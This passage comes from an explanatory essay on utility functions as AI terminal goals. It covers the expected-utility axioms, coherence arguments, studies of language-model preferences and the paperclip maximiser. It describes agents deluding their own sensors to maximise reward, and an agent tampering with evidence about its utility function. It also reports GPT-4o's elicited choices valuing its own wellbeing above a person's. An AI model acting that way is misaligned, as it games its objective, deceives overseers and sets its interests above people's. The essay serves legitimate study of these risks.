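# Utility functions as the terminal goals of AI agents, and why different utility functions lead to competition

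## Agents, preferences and utility functions

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, which is higher the more an agent prefers that outcome. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose between goods and gambles. AI theorists also use them to represent a machine's terminal goals, such as paperclips, scientific discovery or human flourishing. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, agents with different utility functions compete because they need the same scarce resources, so one can get more only if another gets less.

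Two machines are enough to introduce the vocabulary. One values paperclips, the other values staples, and both draw on a single supply of steel, enough for 100 boxes of either product. Each machine is an *agent*, a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects their outcomes to serve its goals. An *outcome* is a way things can end up, such as 100 boxes of paperclips and no staples, or 50 boxes of each. A *preference* is a comparison between outcomes. The paperclip machine prefers the outcome with 100 boxes of paperclips to the even split, and the staple machine ranks the same two outcomes the other way round. (Whether they then fight over the steel or divide it is a separate matter from what each of them wants.)

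Saying that a machine "prefers" something need not imply that it has feelings. Many economists take preferences to be just choices, or dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgment that explains choices. The mathematics is the same on both views.

### Why a ranking is not enough

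If every action led to one known outcome, an agent would need only a ranking of outcomes to choose what to do. The ranking could be expressed in numbers, but only their order would matter, so 3, 2 and 1 would work as well as 300, 7 and 1.

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to guide an agent that is uncertain what its actions will lead to. *Values*, a web page on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), gives the example of a choice between going left, which leaves the world as it is, and going right, which leads either to something better or to something worse. A ranking doesn't determine whether the chance of the better result is worth the risk of the worse one. Averaging the ranking's numbers doesn't help either, because the numbers can change while the order stays the same. Suppose one coin flip is between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes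 numbered 0 and 5. The first flip looks better because it averages 3, while the second averages 2.5. If the top outcome is relabeled 10, the order of the four outcomes is unchanged, but the second flip now averages 5 and looks better. To choose between gambles, an agent needs numbers that also represent how much better one outcome is than another.

### The four axioms

A gamble, or lottery, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what an agent's preferences between gambles must be like for a single utility function to capture them all. In the usual modern statement there are four conditions:

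- *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity.* If B comes between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- *Independence.* If the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does when both become parts of larger gambles that are otherwise the same, with the same chance of the same third prize.

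Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. For example, a person makes no obvious mistake by declining to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a weaker requirement, which most decision theorists accept. An agent may have gaps in its preferences, as long as it could fill them without breaking the other rules.

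The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose the staple machine prefers steel rod to steel sheet, wire to rod, and sheet to wire. A trader offers it rod for the sheet it holds, then wire for the rod, and it accepts both trades. The trader then offers the original sheet back for the wire plus a dollar. The machine prefers sheet to wire, so it pays, and it ends up where it started, less a dollar. In *Utilities and rationality*, a set of slides for an AI course at the University of Central Florida, the agent in this position ends up giving away all its money. The argument assumes that the agent takes each attractive trade as it comes. An agent that foresaw the whole cycle might refuse the first swap.

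Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability can offset them. Many people object that they would refuse any chance of death, however small, for $10. But the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, and crossing a road carries a small chance of death.

The most famous counterexample is to independence, and the French economist Maurice Allais published it in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 tickets and nothing on the last one. Many people choose the sure $2,400. In the second choice, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, and the remaining tickets pay nothing. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500 option.

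No utility function fits both answers. If u is the utility of each prize, taking the sure money means that u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.66 × u($2,400) + 0.01 × u($0). Subtracting 0.66 × u($2,400) from each side shows that 0.34 × u($2,400) must be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0). The second answer requires the reverse. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options, so under independence they should not affect the agent's choice. They do affect people's choices, because a one-in-a-hundred chance of nothing feels different when the alternative is certain money. Decision theorists still disagree about whether that is an error.

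### What the theorem proves, and how to build the numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences obey all four axioms, one can give each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher *expected utility*. The converse holds too: an agent that ranks gambles by expected utility obeys the axioms. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

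EU = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + … + pₙ × u(Oₙ)

where O₁ to Oₙ are the outcomes and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities.

The construction is simple enough to do by hand. The paperclip machine might face three possible outcomes: 100 boxes of paperclips, 50 boxes, or none. We assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. To find the utility of 50 boxes, we offer the machine a choice between 50 boxes for certain and a gamble that yields either 100 boxes or none. The machine takes the gamble when the chance of 100 boxes is close to 1, and takes the certain 50 when that chance is close to 0. Continuity guarantees a probability in between at which the machine is indifferent. If that probability is 70%, 50 boxes have a utility of 0.7, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

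A more complicated gamble might offer a 30% chance of 100 boxes, a 50% chance of 50 boxes and a 20% chance of none. The machine is indifferent between 50 boxes and a 70% chance of the best outcome (with the worst outcome otherwise), so by independence we can swap one for the other inside the gamble. The total chance of the best outcome is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, and the rest is the chance of the worst. We can reduce every gamble in this way to a single chance of the best outcome rather than the worst, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher chance. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, and this argument makes up most of the proof.

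An agent's utility need not be proportional to the amount of what it values. If it were, the machine above would give 50 boxes a utility of 0.5. It gives them 0.7, so it prefers 50 boxes for certain to a 60% chance of 100, although the gamble yields 60 boxes on average. An agent can therefore maximise expected utility and still be cautious about the thing it values.

An agent's preferences come first, and the utility numbers summarise them. The theorem does not require the agent to contain a table of utilities or to do any multiplication; it shows only that an observer can describe the agent as if it did. *Values* treats the utility function as the standard way to represent what an agent is trying to achieve, but also as an idealisation, since most real agents will not literally contain one. Whether today's AI systems have utility functions in any stronger sense is a separate question.

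Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given, as they are in a lottery. In most real choices, the agent has to estimate them. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has weather statistics at best, and has to judge how well they apply to that day. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave conditions under which an agent's preferences reveal both a probability function, which represents its beliefs, and a utility function, which represents its desires. Behaviour depends on both, so two machines with the same utility function can act quite differently if only one of them believes that the steel is about to run out.

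### Why one agent's numbers cannot be added to another's

The choice of 0 and 1 for the worst and best outcomes was arbitrary. If they are 1 and 5 instead, the middle outcome gets a utility of 3.8, which is still 70% of the way from worst to best, and the new function describes the same preferences. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant (u′ = a × u + b, with a above zero) never changes a choice, and no other kind of change preserves all the expected-utility comparisons. Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but a temperature halfway between two others in Celsius is also halfway between them in Fahrenheit.

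For one agent this freedom is harmless. It causes trouble as soon as someone wants to compare two agents. Suppose the staple machine is a plain counter, so that 50 boxes of staples are worth 0.5 on its own 0-to-1 scale. Adding up the two machines' utilities seems to show which use of the steel is best overall:

| Use of the steel | Paperclip machine | Staple machine | Sum | Staple machine, scale × 10 | New sum |
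|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paperclips | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half and half | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5 | 5.7 |
| All staples | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

On the first pair of scales, splitting the steel evenly gives the highest total utility. If the staple machine's utilities are multiplied by ten, which the theorem allows, the highest total comes from turning all the steel into staples, even though neither machine's preferences have changed. The total depends on a choice of units that the machines' preferences don't determine.

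Comparing utilities between people is no easier. Two travellers may rank Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff identically, and accept all the same gambles between them, while one loves Cardiff and the other finds it the least bad of three dull options. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes Jeremy Bentham's view that one might as well "pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Kenneth Arrow held that such comparisons have no meaning. Amartya Sen replied, in effect, that a planner who ranks social arrangements may need more information than preference orderings contain, such as measures of welfare that can be compared between people.

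Adding up different agents' utilities therefore requires a further rule. One rule is to rescale every agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1, as in the first columns of the table. Another is to give each agent a weight. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, defined social welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities, and argued that whether the weights rest on facts or value judgments depends on how much one knows about the individuals. Such rules may be defensible, but they need their own justification, because the four axioms constrain each agent separately and do not specify how to weigh one agent's gains against another's.

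### Terminal and instrumental goals

An agent's *terminal goal* is the goal it pursues for its own sake (other writers say "final" or "ultimate" goal). Its *instrumental goals* are those it pursues because they help to achieve the terminal one. The paperclip machine's terminal goal is to make paperclips, and its instrumental goals are to get steel and turn it into wire, which it bends into paperclips. The staple machine also has getting steel as an instrumental goal, but its terminal goal is to make staples.

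In the formal theory, an agent assigns utility only to outcomes, and it values everything else by its effect on their probabilities. Suppose the machine assigns a utility of 1 to a full run of 100 boxes and 0 to no paperclips, and the steel has a 40% chance of reaching the factory in time for the full run. If it doesn't, there will be no paperclips, so the machine's expected utility is 0.4. Hiring a truck would raise the chance to 90% and the expected utility to 0.9. The truck is therefore worth 0.5 to the machine, although its utility function contains nothing about trucks. If the steel has already arrived, the truck is worth nothing. Instrumental goals change with circumstances in this way even though the terminal goal stays the same.

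An agent can have more than one terminal goal. A person may want health partly for its own sake and partly in order to work, and may want many other things for their own sake too. A single utility function can represent all of these goals, because its values reflect how the agent trades them off against each other. The theory allows almost any terminal goals, because its axioms require only that the agent's preferences be consistent. UCF leaves the choice to the agent and lists power, art, procreation and the number of one's followers among the possibilities.

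That permissiveness makes it hard to infer terminal goals from behaviour. A third machine that piles up steel for years and never makes anything might be saving for an enormous run of paperclips, or it might want the steel for its own sake. If its choices so far fit both descriptions, the axioms don't determine which is right. An observer would have to find a situation where the two goals lead to different choices, for instance by offering the machine finished paperclips in exchange for its steel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related puzzle. Expected utility theory appears to require both that an agent's preferences be consistent and that it prefer the means that serve its ends. The theorems seem to merge these into one requirement, yet there are many ways to be consistent, and perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means that serve one's ends.

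### Self-interest without selfishness

Writers on multi-agent systems often call the agents "self-interested". *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory* (2006), a University of British Columbia lecture, uses the term for an agent that has its own description of the states of the world it likes, which motivates its actions. The term does not imply that agents want to harm one another or care only about things that benefit themselves.

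In the lecture's example, Alice can go to the club, go to the movies or watch a video at home. Alone, she would value these at 100, 50 and 50. She likes Carol, whose company multiplies the value of an outing by 1.5, and hates Bob, whose presence lowers the value by 90 at the club and 40 at the movies. Bob is at the club 60% of the time and Carol 25% of the time; otherwise they are at the movies. If Alice meets both of them at the club, Bob reduces its value from 100 to 10 and Carol raises it to 15. Averaging over all the possibilities gives 51.75 for the club, 46.75 for the movies and 50 for staying in. Alice therefore goes to the club, even though she is more likely to meet Bob there than Carol.

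Other people affect Alice's utility only by affecting her own evening, but her utility could also depend on how their evenings go. A woman who gives her savings to relieve the pain of strangers she will never meet is maximising her own expected utility if her utility rises as their pain falls. One can therefore infer very little about how an agent treats others from the fact that it maximises its own utility, without also knowing what its utility function contains.

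The paperclip machine's utility function counts paperclips. It has no term for staples, positive or negative, so the machine is not hostile to its neighbour and values a full box of staples the same as an empty shelf. If both machines' functions instead counted boxes of paperclips and boxes of staples equally, both machines would still be self-interested in UBC's sense, because each would still act on its own description of the states it likes. But the two descriptions would be the same, so neither machine would have a reason to care which of them gets the steel.

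## In what sense a utility function is an agent's terminal goal

The paperclip machine's description specified its utility function. Real systems come with no such description, so calling a utility function a real system's terminal goal can mean any of three things. It can mean that programmers wrote the function into the system, which uses it to plan. It can mean that an observer inferred the function from the system's choices, as a summary of them. Or it can mean that training produced a goal inside the system that nobody wrote down. The same formula can express all three claims, but they support different predictions.

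### Built-in functions, summaries and learned goals

A traditional chess program has a built-in function that scores positions. The program lists its possible moves, works out the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best score. Anyone who can read the function and has some idea of how far ahead the program searches can predict what it will aim for in a new position. Programmers can also predict the effect of editing such a function. If they replace "paperclips" with "staples" in the paperclip machine's code, the machine will start making staples and will plan as well as before.

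The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem provides only a summary, which supports much less. An observer can use it to predict more choices of the same kind, as long as the agent's preferences don't change. But suppose we have watched the paperclip machine only while steel was plentiful. Our summary covers how it weighs a guaranteed 50 boxes against a gamble on 100. We can't use it to predict whether the machine would buy, beg for or steal more steel when the supply runs out, because we have seen no choices of that sort.

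Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs score well, and this may produce something that works as a goal, an outcome that the system steers towards in many different circumstances. Such a learned goal would support most of the predictions that a built-in function does, including predictions about circumstances that never came up in training, but it is harder to identify. Suppose a company trains a robot to fetch steel rods, and every rod in training happens to be red. The robot may have learned to fetch rods or to fetch red things, and its record so far fits both. The company could test this by seeing whether the robot fetches a blue rod or the red hose next to it. Until then, the company may wrongly feel sure that the robot's goal is to fetch rods.

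The argument that agents with different utility functions compete requires each function to be either built into the agent or a goal it has learned. The argument is about what an agent will do after another agent has taken the steel, a situation it may never have faced. If a utility function only summarizes an agent's past choices, it gives no reason to expect the agent to look for another way to reach the same outcome.

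### Reward, and goals that are simply met

Reward is a number that the training process gives a system for its behaviour, and the learning algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A utility function represents what the system pursues after training. The two can differ, and the reward can also differ from what the designers had in mind. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's systematic error along these lines, into the gap between its average behaviour and the training objective, and the gap between the training objective and the intended one. Suppose designers want usable paperclips and reward a machine for each object that passes a sensor, and the machine ends up pursuing shiny wire. The designers made a mistake by rewarding the sensor count, and the machine then learned to pursue something else.

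Many language models learn from a reward model, a separate network trained on people's ratings to score text, so people can easily mistake the reward model's scores for the language model's own values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, grant that a reward model represents a kind of utility, but warn against conflating it with the language model's own values.

A designer can define an agent's utility as its reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives the formal definition. At each step, the agent receives an observation that includes a reward. Its utility for the history so far equals the latest reward, and it picks the action with the highest expected total utility from then on. Reward is this agent's terminal goal because the designer defined the agent that way, but it need not be the terminal goal of every system that learned from rewards.

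Hibbard also defines a goal-seeking agent, whose utility is 1 at the moment it reaches its goal and 0 at every other moment. A goal that an agent either meets or misses is therefore a utility function with only two values. A discount halves the value with each step of delay, so success is worth 1/8 at step 3 and 1/16 at step 4. Without the discount, the agent's expected utility is its probability of success.

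A goal that is either met or unmet can be represented by a utility function with two values, but most utility functions have more, and this affects behaviour. Suppose one machine's goal is to fill an order for 50 boxes of paperclips, while another machine values every box equally. Each must choose between 49 boxes for certain and a gamble with an even chance of 50 boxes or none. The first machine takes the gamble, because 49 boxes would leave the order unfilled and are worth nothing to it. The second takes the 49 boxes. Knowing only that a machine's goal is paperclips is therefore not enough to predict which option it will choose.

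### What the function is defined over

A utility function also needs a domain, which is the set of things it assigns numbers to. The paperclip machine's function might apply to states of the world, such as how many boxes the warehouse contains. It might apply to whole histories, so that a box made from stolen steel counts for less than an identical box made from bought steel. Or it might apply to the machine's own observations, such as how full the shelves look through its camera. The three functions give the same ranking if the camera is accurate and no steel is stolen. But if the machine can put a photograph of full shelves in front of the lens, the function over observations will rank that as highly as actually filling the shelves, unlike the other two.

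Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied that possibility with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between an agent and its environment and lets the agent rewrite what it observes. Hibbard summarises their argument about an agent whose utility is its reward. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists. If the box exists, using it gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so the value of using it is at least P. If r is the average reward the agent would earn without the box, the value of not using it is at most r × P + (1 − P). When r is 0.8 and P is 0.5, using the box is worth at least 0.5 and not using it at most 0.9, so the agent may well not use it. As the agent explores, it becomes more certain that the box exists. When P reaches 0.9, using the box is worth at least 0.9 and not using it at most 0.82, so the agent uses it. Ring and Orseau argue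 that an agent with a single goal to reach will do the same if its goal is a condition on its observations. Hibbard points out that their arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs.

In his own remedy, the agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, and then computes utility from the state of that model. He explains the idea with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he judges them to be reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs and not about the sight of them, he has a reason to avoid anything that would leave him mistaken about how they are.

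In Hibbard's first worked example, the environment consists of three on-off variables. The agent can observe two of them, and it scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. The variables usually cycle through seven configurations, so the agent can infer the hidden one, but at every step there is a 1% chance that one variable flips and disrupts the cycle. The agent can also throw a switch that replaces its observations with values it chooses.

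After a training period in which the agent learns how the setup works, its expected utility is the probability it assigns to its best guess about the hidden variable. That is 0.5 if it has no information and close to 1 if it has been watching. With the switch on, it would miss the flips, and its later guesses would be worse. It predicts this from its own model, so it leaves the switch off.

Hibbard gives examples but does not prove that every agent of this kind will behave so well. The result also depends on the world being partly unpredictable, because in a fully predictable world an agent with a perfect model would need no further observations, and its utility function would give it no reason to keep its senses clear. In practice, the designer also has to specify the utility function before the agent has learned its model. A goal such as "John Smith is healthy" is useless until the agent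 finds something in its model that matches John Smith and his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same distinction in a different formal setting. A utility function that depends only on the underlying state gives an agent no incentive to deceive itself, while a utility function equal to reward is at its maximum when a delusion keeps the reward at 1. The paper distinguishes this from a subtler kind of cheating, in which an agent that has to learn the correct utility function from evidence might tamper with the evidence so that it seems to support a function that is easier to satisfy.

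The domain of an agent's utility function determines what its terminal goal is. A machine whose utility depends on boxes of paperclips existing and one whose utility depends on seeing them may pass the same factory tests, but the second has much less use for steel once it discovers that it can look at a photograph of the boxes instead.

### If any behaviour fits, what does the function predict?

Any sequence of behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other. By this standard, a broken machine maximises its utility perfectly by twitching, and a stone does so by lying still. If "this system maximises a utility function" is true of everything, then nothing follows from it about steel, survival or competition.

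We can see that such a function is empty when we try to predict behavior with it. A machine that moves left or right ten times can produce 1,024 different sequences, and for each one there is a function that assigns a 1 to that sequence alone. After nine moves, two of these functions still fit everything the machine has done, one in which it goes left next and one in which it goes right.

The usual reply is to allow only simple functions over outcomes. The description "it prefers more boxes of paperclips to fewer" leaves out the machine's individual movements, so it is much shorter than a record of them. It also leads to predictions that could turn out false. The machine should look for another metal if steel becomes expensive, and for a key if someone locks the storeroom. If it stood idle at the locked door, that would be evidence against the description. Hibbard's agents similarly favour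 shorter models of their environment, because shorter models are more likely to hold for new observations.

A simple description that predicts a system's behaviour isn't quite enough to show that the system has a goal. "It prefers lower ground" predicts the course of a river rather well, but a river has no way of responding when its usual means fail. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) contrasts a river in a drought, which does nothing to refill itself, with a thirsty animal, which will travel a long way to find water. Searching for new means to the same end is better evidence of a goal than a good fit to past behaviour.

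Once we restrict the functions in this way, saying that a system maximises one of them becomes a substantial claim. Hägele and colleagues note that among all possible dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time by some rule), those that optimise any given fixed objective have measure zero, so a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one of them. They conclude that AI systems won't act as optimisers unless someone works hard to make them do so.

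### Coherence arguments

The best-known reason to expect advanced AI systems to fall into this tiny class is that agents outside it lose things they value, as the staple machine did when its circular preferences led it to pay a dollar for its own steel sheet. If capable agents notice and correct such losses, or if training removes agents that suffer them, the remaining agents should behave like maximisers of expected utility.

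Philosophers have tightened the argument so that the victim's loss doesn't depend on a trick. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a money-pump argument as one that must show that otherwise rational agents who violate some requirement would, in a possible situation, pay for what they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance which decisions they would face.

The coherence argument makes two assumptions. The first is that the machine cares only about where it ends up. If it enjoys trading, three trades may be worth the dollar it paid. The argument therefore depends on the same restriction to outcomes as the reply to the triviality objection, and it cannot justify that restriction. The second assumption is that something actually imposes the losses. A money pump can be hypothetical when it is used to test rationality, because the possibility of exploitation is enough to reveal a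 flaw. Using it to make forecasts about AI requires real traders, or training tasks that punish the same mistakes.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks a different point in the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that writers on AI risk are vague about which theorems they mean, and that the theorems they cite don't establish what they say. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, starts from an agent that already obeys the axioms, so it doesn't show that an agent that breaks one will lose anything. Thornley focuses on the completeness axiom, which rules out gaps in an agent's preferences.

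Suppose a machine values both paperclips and staples but has no rate of exchange between them. It prefers 60 boxes of paperclips to 59, but has no preference between either amount and 60 boxes of staples. This differs from indifference, because a machine that was indifferent between the staples and 59 boxes of paperclips would prefer 60 boxes of paperclips to the staples. If a trader offers the machine the staples for its 60 boxes of paperclips, it may accept, since it doesn't prefer the paperclips. If the trader then offers 59 boxes of paperclips for the staples, it may accept again, and end up with one box of paperclips fewer than it started with and nothing in return.

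Thornley answers with a rule against choosing any option that you like less than one you turned down earlier. The machine turned down 60 boxes of paperclips when it took the staples, so it now refuses the 59 boxes and keeps the staples. The rule never makes it act against a preference, because it had no preference between the staples and the 59 boxes. A machine that follows the rule can keep this gap in its preferences and lose nothing to the trader, even though no single utility function represents those preferences.

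Some philosophers still see incomplete preferences as a liability. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody holds that agents with such preferences are already open to money pumps, and argues that they can be exploited in another way too. The argument rests on the principle that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. Doody argues that any plausible decision theory that respects this principle and allows incomplete preferences will violate transitivity, which makes the further exploitation possible. Defenders of the coherence argument also ask for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system that keeps such gaps in its preferences, and doubt that there is a sensible one.

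Thornley's rule has the drawback of making the machine's choices depend on its past. Two machines with the same staples and the same preferences will answer the trader differently if only one has already turned down the 60 boxes. But remembering rejected offers is a modest requirement, and I think the rule is a good reason to doubt that the threat of exploitation alone forces capable agents to have a single utility function. Even if it did, that function would summarize the agent's consistent choices, and an agent that consistently prefers to do as little as possible is as hard to exploit as one that wants all the steel.

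### Agents that evolution has shaped

Animals have faced penalties for bad choices for far longer than any machine, and Heylighen describes the values that resulted as a hierarchy of "vicarious selectors" rather than a single utility function. The term comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell and refers to mechanisms inside an organism that reject a harmful action before it can kill the organism. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Pain makes it pull back from a thorn, and a later, more abstract selector lets it see the thorn bush and walk around it. Other selectors monitor energy reserves, inflammation, posture and social standing. Each works on a different part of the problem over a different span of time, and Heylighen holds that the organism never adds up their evaluations. In people, the competing evaluations interact in something more like a discussion.

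He also argues that a complete utility function is physically impossible to compute, because an open environment has too many interacting variables for any computer to evaluate all their combinations. Borrowing from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, he describes success as keeping many connected variables within tolerable limits rather than maximizing a single number.

This argument is conceptual and has no experiment behind it. It counts against the idea that animals have a built-in utility function. It doesn't rule out a utility function as a summary of an animal's choices, because one function could still fit those choices even if the animal keeps no central tally. For humans, at least, answers to Allais's lotteries suggest that the fit is imperfect. Even if a complete utility function is impossible, a machine could use a crude one, since counting boxes of paperclips is easy even in a complicated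 world. The argument counts most strongly against the coherence forecast, because billions of years of selection have produced very capable agents and, if Heylighen is right about how they work, they still don't use a single tally.

Language models pick up preferences from human text and human ratings, but Heylighen thinks they borrow their goals from whoever writes the prompt. Other researchers have tried to measure the models' preferences.

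### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and gave them in pairs to 23 language models. Each model had to say which outcome it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the order reversed and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

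They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If two outcomes lie one unit apart and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the better one about 84% of the time. If no assignment of utilities predicts the choices well, the preferences are not coherent.

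The fit improved steadily as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a preference cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, even when they had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with an election. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Simple statistical probes could recover much of the utility ranking from a model's internal activity. This suggests that the utility function is more than a summary of the model's choices, although it doesn't show that the model acts on the information the probes found.

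Mazeika and colleagues also compared the models' utilities with one another, using cosine similarity, and found that more capable models tended to have more similar utilities. They suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, different companies may be producing models that rank outcomes in much the same way, which we wouldn't expect if each new system's utility function were drawn independently.

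Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the lack of a neutral answer had produced the ranking of nationalities. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose the midpoint in every comparison, and all 11 countries came out exactly equal. (They averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues derived exchange rates from fitted curves, so the two studies did not calculate the same quantity.)

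The same paper also tested smaller changes. Five models answered 180 survey questions with the options listed in ascending or descending order, and replied with either a number or the full text of an option. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between the answers of people in different countries.

A model may give a neutral answer even when it has a preference, because developers train models to avoid taking sides. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' tastes in film, defends forced choices on the grounds that they expose leanings a trained refusal would hide, though it concedes that the results can be unstable. But a forced choice doesn't show whether an answer reflects a hidden preference or is arbitrary. It also rules out in advance the gaps that Thornley describes, since a model with no preference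 between two outcomes must still choose one, and a small habit of phrasing could then decide the choice consistently.

Models seem less consistent when asked for numbers instead of choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models estimate what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and compared the answers with those of the best-fitting utility function. They found large and persistent inconsistencies. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so this result doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, but it suggests that a model with consistent pairwise choices won't always be consistent about how much things are worth.

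A model's stated preferences may also differ from its behavior. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles models state with the ones that govern their choices in detailed scenarios. The results varied by model and topic, and Claude's answers about its principles were so neutral that they gave no stated preference to compare.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, devised a more demanding test, based on the premise that a model that wants one outcome more than another should work harder to bring it about. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models, on outcomes concerning religions, animal species, countries and policies. The models' preferences remained coherent, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for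 an imaginary competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. That outcome ranked high for the model in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three language models judged the resulting pairs without knowing which entry came from which version.

| What the two prompts compared | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
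| Strong urging to do well against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Over 8,400 pairs, the models' own preferences made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. The other comparisons show that the models could have done better work and that the judges could have detected it. The drop in quality for harmful causes shows that a promised consequence can affect the work, at least when training has probably taught models to avoid that consequence.

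The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and a preference could affect behavior other than effort on a writing task. Zhou and Ackerman report that an earlier study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences affected which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. On present evidence, the fitted utilities summarize one kind of choice well but predict effort poorly, and a learned terminal goal should predict both.

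Hägele and colleagues instead studied coherence by looking at mistakes. A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while the failures of a model with no steady goal should vary. They asked a model the same questions at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. They measure incoherence as variance's share of total error, which can rise even as a model improves. For example, if a model's error falls from 40 points (30 of bias and 10 of variance) to 10 points (4 of bias and 6 of variance), its incoherence rises from 25% to 60%.

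They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This held even among attempts at the same question, so harder questions can't be the whole explanation. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world usually can't undo an action and try again.

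Hägele and colleagues predict from this that the failures of advanced systems will more often resemble industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. The models they tested date from 2025, and nearly all the tasks had correct answers that someone else had chosen, so the experiments provide little evidence about any goals the models might have of their own. A system with a steady goal could also make scattered errors if it pursued that goal clumsily. In one experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, which means that the larger networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

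## Examples from paperclips to human flourishing

If a machine competently pursued a steady goal, the result would depend on which outcome its utility function ranks highest. One can examine any utility function by imagining a world that maximizes it. That world is often bad for people, even when the goal sounds modest or kind.

### The paperclip maximiser

The machine that wants steel for its boxes of paperclips is a milder version of the paperclip maximiser, the best-known thought experiment in AI safety. In *Paperclip maximizer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines this agent by a utility function proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One paperclip that lasts a thousand years is worth as much as a thousand that last a year each, so the agent has a reason to keep its paperclips from rusting as well as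 to make more. Its utility also never levels off, so it would accept any gamble that yields more paperclips on average, including those the factory machine turned down.

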